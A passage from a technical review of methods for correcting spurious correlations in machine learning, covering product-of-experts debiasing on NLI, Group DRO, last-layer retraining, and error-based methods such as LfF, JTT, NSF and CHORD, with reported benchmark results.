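| Hand-made overlap features | 86.5% | 81.7% | 68.9% | 58.8% |

BERT's performance dropped less than the other models' on MNLI. He et al. suggest that a model's capacity limits what it can learn beyond a bag of words, and that DA in particular has little else to use once the correction removes that information.

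The gains were weaker on stress tests, which add an irrelevant phrase to ordinary examples. When the phrase was "false is not true", BERT's F1 score for entailments was 2.4 after standard training and between 4.3 and 17.9 after DRiFt. When it was "true is true", which lowers the share of overlapping words, the F1 score after standard training was 19.2. DRiFt raised this to 27.5 with the hypothesis-only model but lowered it to 18.3 with the bag of words and 15.0 with the hand-made features.

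The hand-made bias-only model, built on overlap and negation, should have failed badly on these stress tests, but it didn't. He et al. infer that the added phrases may confuse models in other ways, perhaps because such sentences are unusual. If so, the tests only partly measure reliance on the named bias.

### The same correction on other tasks

Clark and colleagues also began with a planted bias, a token that matched the label in 80% of MNLI training examples. When the token was random at test time, the standard model's accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained with random tokens. The product of experts reached 76.3%, recovering about 70% of the difference.

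On HANS, their product of experts raised BERT's overall accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, using a bias-only model based on overlap. Simply giving less weight to examples that the bias-only model got right did slightly better, at 69.2%. These averages conceal much larger changes in opposite directions:

| HANS subset | Entailments, standard | Entailments, product | Non-entailments, standard | Non-entailments, product |
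|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexical overlap | 96.3% | 53.7% | 49.0% | 81.3% |
| Subsequence | 99.6% | 69.5% | 7.9% | 62.9% |
| Constituent | 99.3% | 70.9% | 22.3% | 69.2% |

On the lexical overlap subset, overall accuracy fell by about 5 points because the loss on entailments was larger than the gain on non-entailments. Reporting only the bias-conflicting examples would have shown a gain of 32 points.

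The product of experts improved accuracy only slightly on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images in which the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set. With a bias-only model that received only the question type, the method raised accuracy from 39.2% to 39.9%. The learned-mixin, which adjusts the influence of the bias-only model for each example, reached 48.7%, and 52.1% with the penalty that Clark and colleagues tuned on the test set.

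Results on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, show how much debiasing can depend on the quality of prior knowledge. Each passage in the test contains an added misleading sentence that shares many words with the question. Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model that favours sentences with such words, and the product of experts raised the F1 score from 42.5 to 44.4. They then excluded pronouns and numbers from the word comparison, because the misleading sentences never share these with the question, and the score rose to 47.2. Knowing how the test set was made more than doubled the gain. A developer who knew only that models over-rely on shared words would have had no reason to exclude pronouns and numbers.

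### Information about the bias inside the model

A model can make less biased predictions without losing the information the bias depends on. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this by freezing a trained model and fitting a linear classifier, called a probe, to its internal representation. The probe had to detect the biased feature, such as whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. They used equal numbers of examples with and without the feature, so the probe could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

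They measured how easily the probe could extract the feature with a compression ratio,

C = (bits needed to encode the answers by uniform guessing) / (bits needed with the help of the representation).

A higher ratio means the feature is easier to extract. For word overlap in MNLI, the ratio was 1.9 for BERT before any training on NLI and 3.2 after standard training. After training with debiasing methods, including product of experts, it was between 3.6 and 4.9. Yet the same methods raised accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS from 38.9% to between 53.2% and 75.3%.

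The pattern was common but not universal. Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation between robustness and ease of extraction in six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, but each comparison included only six to eight models. For word overlap in SNLI, two debiased models were more robust, but the feature was no easier to extract from them. Better evidence comes from varying the strength of a single debiasing method on MNLI, where stronger debiasing made overlap easier to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports a similar increase for every debiasing method it tested except its own.

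Easier extraction is not necessarily a fault. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that a representation of negation may help a model generalise, and Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument about features that a task needs. A model may also have to detect a misleading cue in order to discount it. But the result means that better predictions on HANS are not evidence that the representation is free of the bias. A new classifier trained on that representation could bring the bias back.

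### Group DRO

The experiments so far describe the bias through a bias-only model. If each training example has a group label instead, a method can try to improve the worst group directly. Sagawa and colleagues do this with Group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any group. Training starts with equal weights q_g for all groups and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group g and an example from it, and compute the model's loss ℓ on the example.
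2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Update the model with the usual gradient for that example, multiplied by q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight during training, so the model learns more from their examples. Once trained, the model takes only the input, without the group label.

Group DRO at first failed on large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no training loss for the group weights to correct, even in the worst group. On CelebA, both standard training and Group DRO had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. The remedy was to prevent this perfect fit by stopping training early or strongly penalising large parameters. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for standard training and 86.7% for Group DRO.

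Models overfit small groups more easily, so Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds, whose smallest group has 56 training examples, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MNLI, compared with 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% for standard training. Average accuracy fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MNLI. Sampling each group equally often did nearly as well on the two image datasets but slightly worse than standard training on MNLI, where it seems to have given too much weight to the rarest group.

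These results also depend on group labels in the validation data, because Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. For Waterbirds, they built a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. They acknowledge that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

### Retraining only the last layer

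Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that much of the harm arises in a network's last layer, which combines the extracted features into a prediction. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the standard way. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised its worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 94.7% reached by a network trained on balanced data. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

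Their method, deep feature reweighting or DFR, has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Take a small held-out dataset with group labels, and sample the same number of examples from each group.
3. Discard the network's last layer and fit a new one to this balanced sample by logistic regression, with a penalty that lets it drop irrelevant features.

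They repeat the last two steps with ten different samples and average the resulting weights. Reusing training examples for the new layer worked considerably worse than using held-out ones, as Pfeuffer and colleagues found for brain scans.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as much as Group DRO did. It also lowered average accuracy by about 4 points on both datasets. Unlike Group DRO, it needs no group labels for the main training data, and refitting one layer takes little time. But someone still has to name the biased feature and label enough held-out examples from the rare groups.

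The network also has to contain the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but it reached 94% on grey backgrounds. The bird and the background predict the label equally well in that training data, so the network's ability to distinguish the birds probably comes largely from its earlier training on ImageNet.

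They then tested networks without such pretraining on images that had a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture below. The picture, which was the core feature, remained easy to extract except when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the pictures were cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than the digits.

Networks trained on ImageNet often classify by texture instead of shape. Refitting the last layer only partly corrects this, because that layer can only use the features that the rest of the network provides. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

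More recent methods try to change those features too. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCER, which computes the average representation of each group. The difference between groups with the same label but different backgrounds indicates a biased direction, and the difference between those with the same background but different labels indicates a core direction. SCER adds terms to the worst-group loss that penalize the last layer for relying on the biased direction and reward it for relying on the core direction.

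The table compares worst-group accuracies. The second row gives the results for Group DRO that Park and colleagues cite from an earlier benchmark.

| Method | Waterbirds, standard training | Waterbirds, with method | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, with method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group DRO, original result (2019) | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Group DRO, as cited in 2025 | 69.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 89.0% |
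| DFR (2022) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| SCER (2025) | 69.1% | 91.2% | 62.6% | 91.4% |

SCER is 2.5 points better than the original Group DRO on CelebA and about equal on Waterbirds, so most of the progress on these two named biases had come by 2019. The two results for Group DRO on Waterbirds differ by almost 13 points, much more than the three methods' best results do. Small differences between papers therefore mean little unless the methods are compared under the same conditions.

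### Groups that do not match the cause

Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the group labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for standard training. Lipstick is a good enough proxy for gender to separate most of the bias-conflicting examples from the rest.

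A more serious problem arises when developers choose groups because a model performs unequally across them. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, give the example of a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Resampling the data by sex did not help. Later research found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and heart monitor wires, and that the model used these objects to predict disease. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

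Alloula and colleagues built four datasets from digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and CivilComments, each with a label Y, a biased feature A and a second attribute S. In the chest X-rays, for example, Y is fluid around the lungs, A is a pacemaker and S is the patient's sex. A agrees with the label in 95% of training examples with one value of S and 80% of those with the other. In the test data, all combinations are equally common. Models trained with the standard method relied on A, and their AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on the test data.

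Accuracy on the validation data differs greatly between the two values of S, so a practitioner would naturally correct for S. Alloula and colleagues tried this with four methods, including Group DRO and resampling. Using S to define the groups gave worse results than standard training in 10 of 16 experiments. The table shows how equally Group DRO and resampling treated the two values of S, averaged across the two methods.

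| Groups used for correction | Accuracy for the worse value of S | Gap between the two values |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| S and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| A and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| A, S and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping by the feature that caused the gap between the values of S reduced the gap most. Grouping by S alone worked no better than grouping at random.

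If the examples form two groups in which A agrees with the label 95% and 80% of the time, no weighting of the groups can reduce the overall agreement below 80%. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of A and the label reduces the agreement to 50%. However, 80% of the bias-conflicting examples have the same value of S, so this weighting creates a new correlation between S and the label. Including S in the groups as well removes that correlation.

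Alloula and colleagues checked this explanation by calculating, for each choice of groups, how close reweighting could bring the training distribution to the test distribution. Models performed better when reweighting could bring the two closer together, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. Splitting groups more finely made little difference, and Group DRO and resampling tolerated errors in up to about 10% of the group labels.

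The calculation requires both A and the test distribution, and developers rarely know both outside such experiments. A gap in accuracy between men and women can show that something is wrong without showing that the model relies on chest drains. Alloula and colleagues therefore advise developers to investigate the cause first, and not to apply these corrections if they have no idea whether the recorded attributes are related to the bias.

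## Experiments with methods that guess the bias from a model's own errors

When the biased feature is unknown, a method can still try to guess which training examples conflict with it. Such methods usually assume that biased features are easier to learn than core ones. If so, a small or briefly trained model should rely mostly on the biased feature, and its errors should identify the bias-conflicting examples. A second model can then be trained with more weight on those examples, much as it would be with group labels.

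The theorem of Lin and colleagues implies that this assumption can't hold for every dataset, so its usefulness depends on how often it holds for real datasets.

### Why early errors might mark the bias

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested the assumption by training networks for two tasks on the same biased images. In their version of Colored MNIST, the labels are correct and each digit has its own colour in 99% of the training images. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the colour. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, after giving each kind of object its own corruption, such as blur. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the two features are unrelated.

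| Task | Biased feature | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Recognise the digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Recognise the colour | Digit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Recognise the object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Recognise the corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation was equally strong whichever feature was the target, but it did serious harm only when the biased feature was easier to learn. In those cases, the loss on examples that fit the bias quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it fell. When the bias was harmless, the two losses were nearly the same. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) reports the same asymmetry for X-rays from different sources. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to recognise the source, but one trained to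 recognise the source showed almost no sign of learning about pneumonia.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, make the assumption precise for a simplified model of a very wide network. Let α be the share of training examples in which the biased feature points to the correct label, and let β_b and β_c measure how strongly the biased and core features drive early learning. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at the start of training if

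β_b (2α − 1) > β_c.

The biased feature needs to be only 11% stronger than the core feature when α = 0.95, but 67% stronger when α = 0.8. Whether early errors mark the bias therefore depends on both how common the bias is and how easy the feature is to learn.

When there are several biased features, the loss on an example rises at first only if the biased features that point to the wrong label outweigh the core feature and the biased features that point to the right label together. An example that conflicts with a weak bias but fits a strong one therefore won't stand out by its loss.

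### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues turned their observation into an algorithm, LfF, that trains two networks at the same time. The first network is meant to be as biased as possible. It minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss,

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. The network therefore concentrates on the examples it already predicts well, which should reinforce its early reliance on the biased feature.

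The second network minimises the ordinary loss, but multiplies each example's loss by

W = L_B / (L_B + L_D),

where L_B and L_D are the ordinary losses of the biased and the second network on that example. The weight is close to 1 if the biased network does much worse than the second one, and close to 0 if it does much better.

On the ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, LfF raised accuracy on balanced test images from 77.6% to 85.4% when 95% of the training images fitted the bias, and from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% did. Group DRO, which received the colour labels, reached 84.5% and 59.7%. On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 52.5% to 81.2% for recognising hair colour, close to Group DRO's 83.4%. The gain was smaller for recognising heavy makeup, where accuracy rose from 33.8% to 45.5%.

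The special loss was essential. On Colored MNIST, with 99% of the images fitting the bias, LfF reached 74.0% accuracy. Training its first network with the ordinary loss reduced this to 49.9%, no better than standard training. An ordinary network classified about half of the bias-conflicting digits correctly, so many of the examples that LfF needed to find were not among its errors.

Nam and colleagues also built a more realistic test from photographs of six activities. The training photographs show each activity in a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test photographs show it elsewhere. LfF raised average accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs one yes-or-no judgement from a person, about whether the bias in the data is easy to learn.

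### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found that a simpler procedure, JTT, worked better than LfF:

1. Train a standard model for a limited number of passes over the data.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new model from scratch on data containing λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.

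Training of the first model has to stop before it fits nearly every example and leaves the error set nearly empty. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked well, but stopping much earlier or later did not.

The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
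| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and Group DRO, but only 48% on MNLI. It also lowered average accuracy, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues chose the settings of every method using group labels in the validation data, so the bias was not fully unknown in these experiments.

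The first model's errors contain most of the worst group, but they contain much else besides:

| Dataset | Share of the worst group that is in the error set | Worst group's share of the error set | Worst group's share of the training data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

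The error set is a good guide to the bias on Waterbirds but a poor one on MNLI. Waterbirds on land are 16 times as common in the Waterbirds error set as in the training data. In the MNLI error set, entailments with a negation word, which conflict directly with the bias, are only 1.14 times as common as in the training data. Most of the first model's errors on MNLI probably come from sentence pairs that are hard for other reasons.

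JTT's gains come partly from examples that fit the bias. Waterbirds on water fit it, but they are 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data, probably because waterbirds are the rarer label. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The mix of groups mattered much more than which examples represented each group, since replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

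JTT chooses its error set once, before it trains the second model. A related form of robust optimisation keeps recalculating which examples have the highest loss and trains on those. It improved worst-group accuracy much less than JTT did, to 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. JTT also performed worse when Liu and colleagues updated its error set frequently, probably because a model that is already less biased makes different errors.

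### A reweighting example

In the earlier worked example, feature b predicts the correct label 90% of the time and g 80% of the time. Suppose b is easier to learn and JTT's first model uses only b. The error set then contains the 10% of examples in which b is wrong.

With λ copies of these, the examples in which b is right have a total weight of 0.9 and the others have 0.1λ. Observing b now multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 9/λ. The copying doesn't change g's reliability, so g still multiplies the odds by 4. An ideal second model follows g if λ is between 2.25 and 36. It follows b if λ is smaller and predicts the opposite of b if λ is larger.

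The table gives the second model's accuracy when the biased feature becomes random under Q.

| Copies (λ) | Second model follows | Accuracy on P | Accuracy on Q if b is biased | Accuracy on Q if b is core |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | b | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 9 | g | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 50 | The opposite of b | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The last two columns describe the same models. If b is the core feature, the model errs on the examples in which b is wrong, and giving those examples more weight makes the model rely on the bias.

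LfF's weights work similarly. If the biased network follows b with 90% confidence and the second network starts by giving each label a probability of 50%, the weights are 0.13 where b is right and 0.77 where it is wrong. The ratio of 5.8 is in the useful range. If the special loss pushed the biased network's confidence to 99%, the ratio would start at 61, which is too high. Strengthening the first network's bias can therefore be harmful when the labels are noisy, even though it was essential on Nam and colleagues' clean data.

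### Weak models for text

The product of experts needs a bias-only model, which He and colleagues built from known cues. Three later papers on text propose ways to build one automatically. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train a model on a random sample of the data small enough that it should learn superficial patterns and little else. They then use its predictions in existing debiasing methods, such as reweighting and the product of experts.

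In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2021) limit the size of the bias-only model instead of the amount of data. They train a very small version of BERT in the standard way, freeze it and combine it with a full-sized BERT in a product of experts. The method is the same as DRiFt, except that researchers don't hand-pick the bias-only model's inputs.

In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) train a small and a large model together. They make the two models' predictions conditionally independent given the label, as the derivation of the product of experts assumes, to stop both from learning the same patterns. After training, they keep only the large model.

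All three papers report better results on test sets built to expose known biases. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, for example, gained about ten points on questions about images. But researchers had found these biases because ordinary models learned them so readily, so the tests favour the assumption that biases are easy to learn. A weak model also learns some valid rules, which the product of experts removes along with the bias.

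### When the assumption fails

Nam and colleagues' experiment includes a case, colour recognition, in which the core feature is the easier one to learn. Standard training worked almost perfectly there, so there was no bias to correct. A developer who doesn't know this might apply a correction anyway and get a worse model. When Lin and colleagues made colour the core feature, LfF did worse than standard training.

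A less obvious problem arises when a network learns both features at the same time. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this with strings of 1s and −1s. Some positions determine the label through a core function, and others determine a biased feature that agrees with the label in 90% of examples. They compared two kinds of function:

- **Parity** is the product of d positions. It gives a network little partial information, and the difficulty grows very quickly with d. When the biased feature depended on 4 positions and the core feature on 10, the network learned the biased feature first and the core feature much later.
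- **A staircase** is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, up to a product of d positions. A network learns it one term at a time, so it makes progress on the biased and core features together.

JTT identified the bias-conflicting examples in the parity case, but in a harder staircase case its guesses were poor at every stopping point. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between flagged and bias-conflicting examples by dividing the number that were both by the number that were either, and the result never reached 0.5. They found the same with pairs of pictures in which a cat or dog determined the label and a truck or car was the biased feature.

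Retraining with the most accurate guess from any stopping point gave a worst-group accuracy of 42% on the staircase data and 53% on the pictures. Random guessing would give 50%. Yet refitting the last layer on balanced data gave an average accuracy of about 81% on the staircase data and 78% on the pictures. The networks had learned a lot about the core features, and the methods failed because they couldn't find the right examples.

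Qiu and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks favor these methods because the biased features are much simpler than the core features. In Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, networks clearly learn one after the other. On the datasets they tested with naturally occurring biases, including MNLI and CivilComments, the methods did poorly at identifying the bias-conflicting examples.

Their theory also suggests why the separation can be so clear in the easy cases. Once part of a network has learned a biased feature that agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples, the gradient towards the core feature falls to 4α(1 − α) times its value without the bias. This factor is 36% for α = 0.9 but only 4% for α = 0.99.

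A model's errors can also come from wrong labels. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* explains that the generalized cross-entropy loss was originally a method for noisy labels. Networks tend to fit correctly labeled examples before mislabeled ones, and the loss helps them ignore the mislabeled ones. LfF uses the same loss to find examples to weight more heavily in training, including mislabeled ones.

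Suppose that the background suits the bird in 95% of images and that annotators mislabel 5% of images at random. A model that follows the background then misclassifies 9.5% of the images. Half of these are correctly labeled birds on an unusual background, and the other half are mislabeled birds on their usual background. Adding enough copies of the misclassified images to make the background uninformative would reduce the share of correctly labeled images from 95% to 75%. If the background suited the bird in 99% of images, wrong labels would account for 84% of the errors. The method therefore becomes less precise as the bias gets stronger and developers need it more.

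The results for Colored MNIST provide some evidence of this. LfF did well on Nam and colleagues' version, which has clean labels, but badly on the version with noisy labels that Lin and colleagues used. The two versions also differ in other ways, such as the number of classes, so label noise may not be the only reason.

### Using distances instead of errors

Recent methods look for better evidence than misclassification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use an example's position in a trained network's representation. Their method, NSF, has four steps:

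1. Compute the average representation of each class, and split the class into examples that are closer to their own class's average and examples that are closer to another's.
2. Take the midpoint between the averages of these two subsets. If the subsets differ mainly in the biased feature, it cancels out there.
3. Learn to rescale and shift each component of the representation so that examples move towards the midpoint for their class.
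4. Fit a new last layer to the transformed representations, sampling equally from the two subsets.

In place of knowledge of the bias, NSF relies on the assumption that the biased feature is stronger in the representation than the core feature. Li and colleagues prove that the split is correct in a simple model where the core feature has size 1, the biased feature has size B, and (2α − 1)B² > 1. This is the same inequality that Fazla and Hashemi derived for early learning, with B² as the ratio of the two strengths, although Li and colleagues present their assumption as an alternative to assuming that simple features are biased. A strong core feature would mislead NSF for the same reason it misleads JTT.

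NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA and from 68.1% to 73.1% on MNLI. On CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, although average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.9%. When the task on CelebA was to recognise gender, with hair colour as the possible bias, standard training already scored 90.6% in the worst group and NSF added only two points.

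Li and colleagues did not use group labels for training or tuning, but they fitted the transformation to the validation data. This makes their 91.1% result on Waterbirds hard to interpret. The background doesn't help predict the label in that dataset's balanced validation set, so a last layer fitted to it should not learn to rely on the background, even if the method has not found the bias. CelebA is a better test because its validation set has the same bias as its training set.

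### Selecting data by how quickly a model learns it

Fazla and Hashemi keep the assumption that networks learn biased features faster, but use it to select a small training set. They first train a biased network for a tenth of the usual time, giving more weight after each pass to the examples with the lowest loss. They then use a product of experts to train a second network on what the first does not capture.

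The method records each example's average loss over the training of each network. It uses this average in place of a memorisation score, which takes more compute to calculate. A memorisation score measures how much a model's chance of classifying an example correctly depends on having trained on it. A high average loss in the biased network suggests that the example conflicts with the bias, while a high loss in the second network suggests that the example's core feature is hard to recognise. The method first selects examples that seem to conflict with the bias, then fills the remaining places from the other examples, taking into account how hard their core features are to recognise. An ordinary model then trains on the selection.

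Separating the two kinds of difficulty is meant to address the problem with JTT's error set, and it partly worked on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi trained one network on the birds alone and another on the backgrounds alone. The biased network's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the background-only network's scores and 0.57 with the bird-only network's. A biased network trained with LfF's loss separated the two less well, with similarities of 0.77 and 0.64.

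Training on the selected tenth of the data raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% on Waterbirds and from 66.0% to 84.3% on UrbanCars-B, in which the background predicts the type of car. Fazla and Hashemi report that they used no group labels and did no tuning. However, they took their training settings from earlier studies, many of which had used group labels to choose those settings. They also switched off one of the selection rules for Colored MNIST because the scores on that dataset did not vary enough.

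The fraction of data to keep matters more. About 5% of the examples in Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B conflict with the bias, so if the method keeps 10% of the data, up to half of what it keeps can be conflicting examples. When it kept 80%, worst-group accuracy was only 83.7% on Waterbirds and 73.9% on UrbanCars-B. Fazla and Hashemi leave this fraction to the user, but a user who doesn't know the bias has no obvious way to choose it.

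### Comparing several representations

In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) address a weakness of NSF. Its single network may not clearly separate the biased feature from other differences between examples. They note that errors and losses can also reflect label noise or task difficulty. Their method, CHORD, instead assumes that a bias blurred in one representation will be clearer in another, and that the original network has learned the core features well enough to use them.

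CHORD collects representations from several pretrained networks, such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions. In each representation, it splits every class using the same distance rule as NSF. It then tests each split in the network it is correcting by learning a transformation that removes the difference between the two subsets. If this moves an outlying example back towards its own class, CHORD treats the example as probably bias-conflicting. When it refits the last layer, CHORD generally gives more weight to examples with support from more representations.

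The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

CHORD's results are higher than the published results for Group DRO on every dataset except MNLI. Li and colleagues used no group labels, and they give fixed values for the method's two main settings without explaining how they chose them. The Waterbirds result depends on a balanced validation set, as NSF's does, because they fitted almost every step of the correction to that set.

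Two further tests are more informative about unknown biases. In the first, they trained one model to recognise emotions in recorded speech and measured its worst-group accuracy under five groupings of the speakers by sex, race and age. CHORD improved on standard training for all five, raising the average from 59.6% to 67.0%. In the second, they reused the settings for recognising hair colour on CelebA to recognise gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.0%, so the same settings worked when the core and biased features were swapped.

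The extra representations seem to contain useful information. When Li and colleagues replaced all six pretrained networks' splits on CelebA with random ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%. But in another test, adding a single random split to the original network's split raised worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to between 83.2% and 83.8%. A small gain from adding one network is therefore weak evidence that the network has revealed a bias.

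### Training models to disagree and asking for labels

Instead of trusting one guess, a method can produce several candidate models and ask a person for a few labels to choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which introduces DivDis. Their method needs labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from Q:

1. Train a network with several output layers, called heads. Each head has to predict the training labels well, while a penalty discourages the heads from making related predictions on the unlabeled inputs.
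2. Obtain labels for a few of those inputs, preferably ones on which the heads disagree, and keep the head that gets the most right.

If birds and backgrounds always match in the training data, JTT would not help, because a model that classifies by background makes no training errors. DivDis can still train one head to recognise the bird and another to recognise the background, as long as some of the unlabeled images show a bird on an unusual background.

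The labels supply information that the training data lack. In the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, where either X₁ or X₂ could be the core feature, suppose one head follows each feature and the biased one matches the label in only 10% of examples from Q. When the heads disagree, the one that follows the core feature is right 96% of the time if X₁ is core and 98% of the time if X₂ is, so a single label is nearly enough to choose the right head. If the biased feature is random in Q instead, these figures fall to 75% and 85%, but a majority vote over 15 such labels still chooses correctly at least 98% of the time. The person labeling the examples doesn't need to know what the heads have learned.

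The selected head can be no better than the best candidate. DivDis works best when several rules fit the training data equally well. In the counterexample, X₂ predicts the training labels better than X₁, so the requirement to fit the training data pushes every head towards X₂. And if the heads differ in something irrelevant to the bias, such as image brightness, using labels to choose among them will only find the best of several biased models.

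## Independent comparisons: model selection and several biases at once

Most results for a debiasing method come from the people who invented it. They choose the datasets, the network and the competing methods, and they may tune their own method more carefully than the others. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) gives examples of the resulting mismatches. Some papers use Colored MNIST with two classes and others with ten, and one paper compared results on CelebA without accounting for differences in network size. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also finds that researchers rarely test a method against its closest alternatives.

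A third-party comparison gives every method the same network, tuning budget and rule for choosing the final model. Delzer and Bender note that earlier comparisons of this kind had mixed results, and that standard training sometimes matched or beat the newest methods. However, few comparisons are fully independent, because the researchers who run them often also propose their own method.

### Seven biases in one dataset

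Shrestha and colleagues compared standard training with seven debiasing methods. Five of these use labels for the biased features during training:

- Group upweighting gives more weight to examples from small groups.
- Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group.
- RUBi uses a bias-only model to give more weight to examples that the biased features do not predict.
- LNL penalises a representation from which another network can predict the biased feature.
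- IRMv1 treats the groups as environments.

The other two, LfF and spectral decoupling, train without such labels. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, so that one dominant feature does not stop the network from learning others.

This comparison uses Biased MNIST, a dataset built for it, in which each image is a 3 × 3 grid with a digit in one cell. Seven features correlate with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the type and colour of a texture, and the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells. Each feature has ten possible values. It takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time in the training data and 10% of the time in the test data, the rate expected by chance.

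They also used CelebA and GQA, a dataset of questions about images. The table gives unbiased accuracy, which weights all groups equally. For GQA, this is the average of the accuracy on common answers and the accuracy on rare answers.

| Method | Uses bias labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
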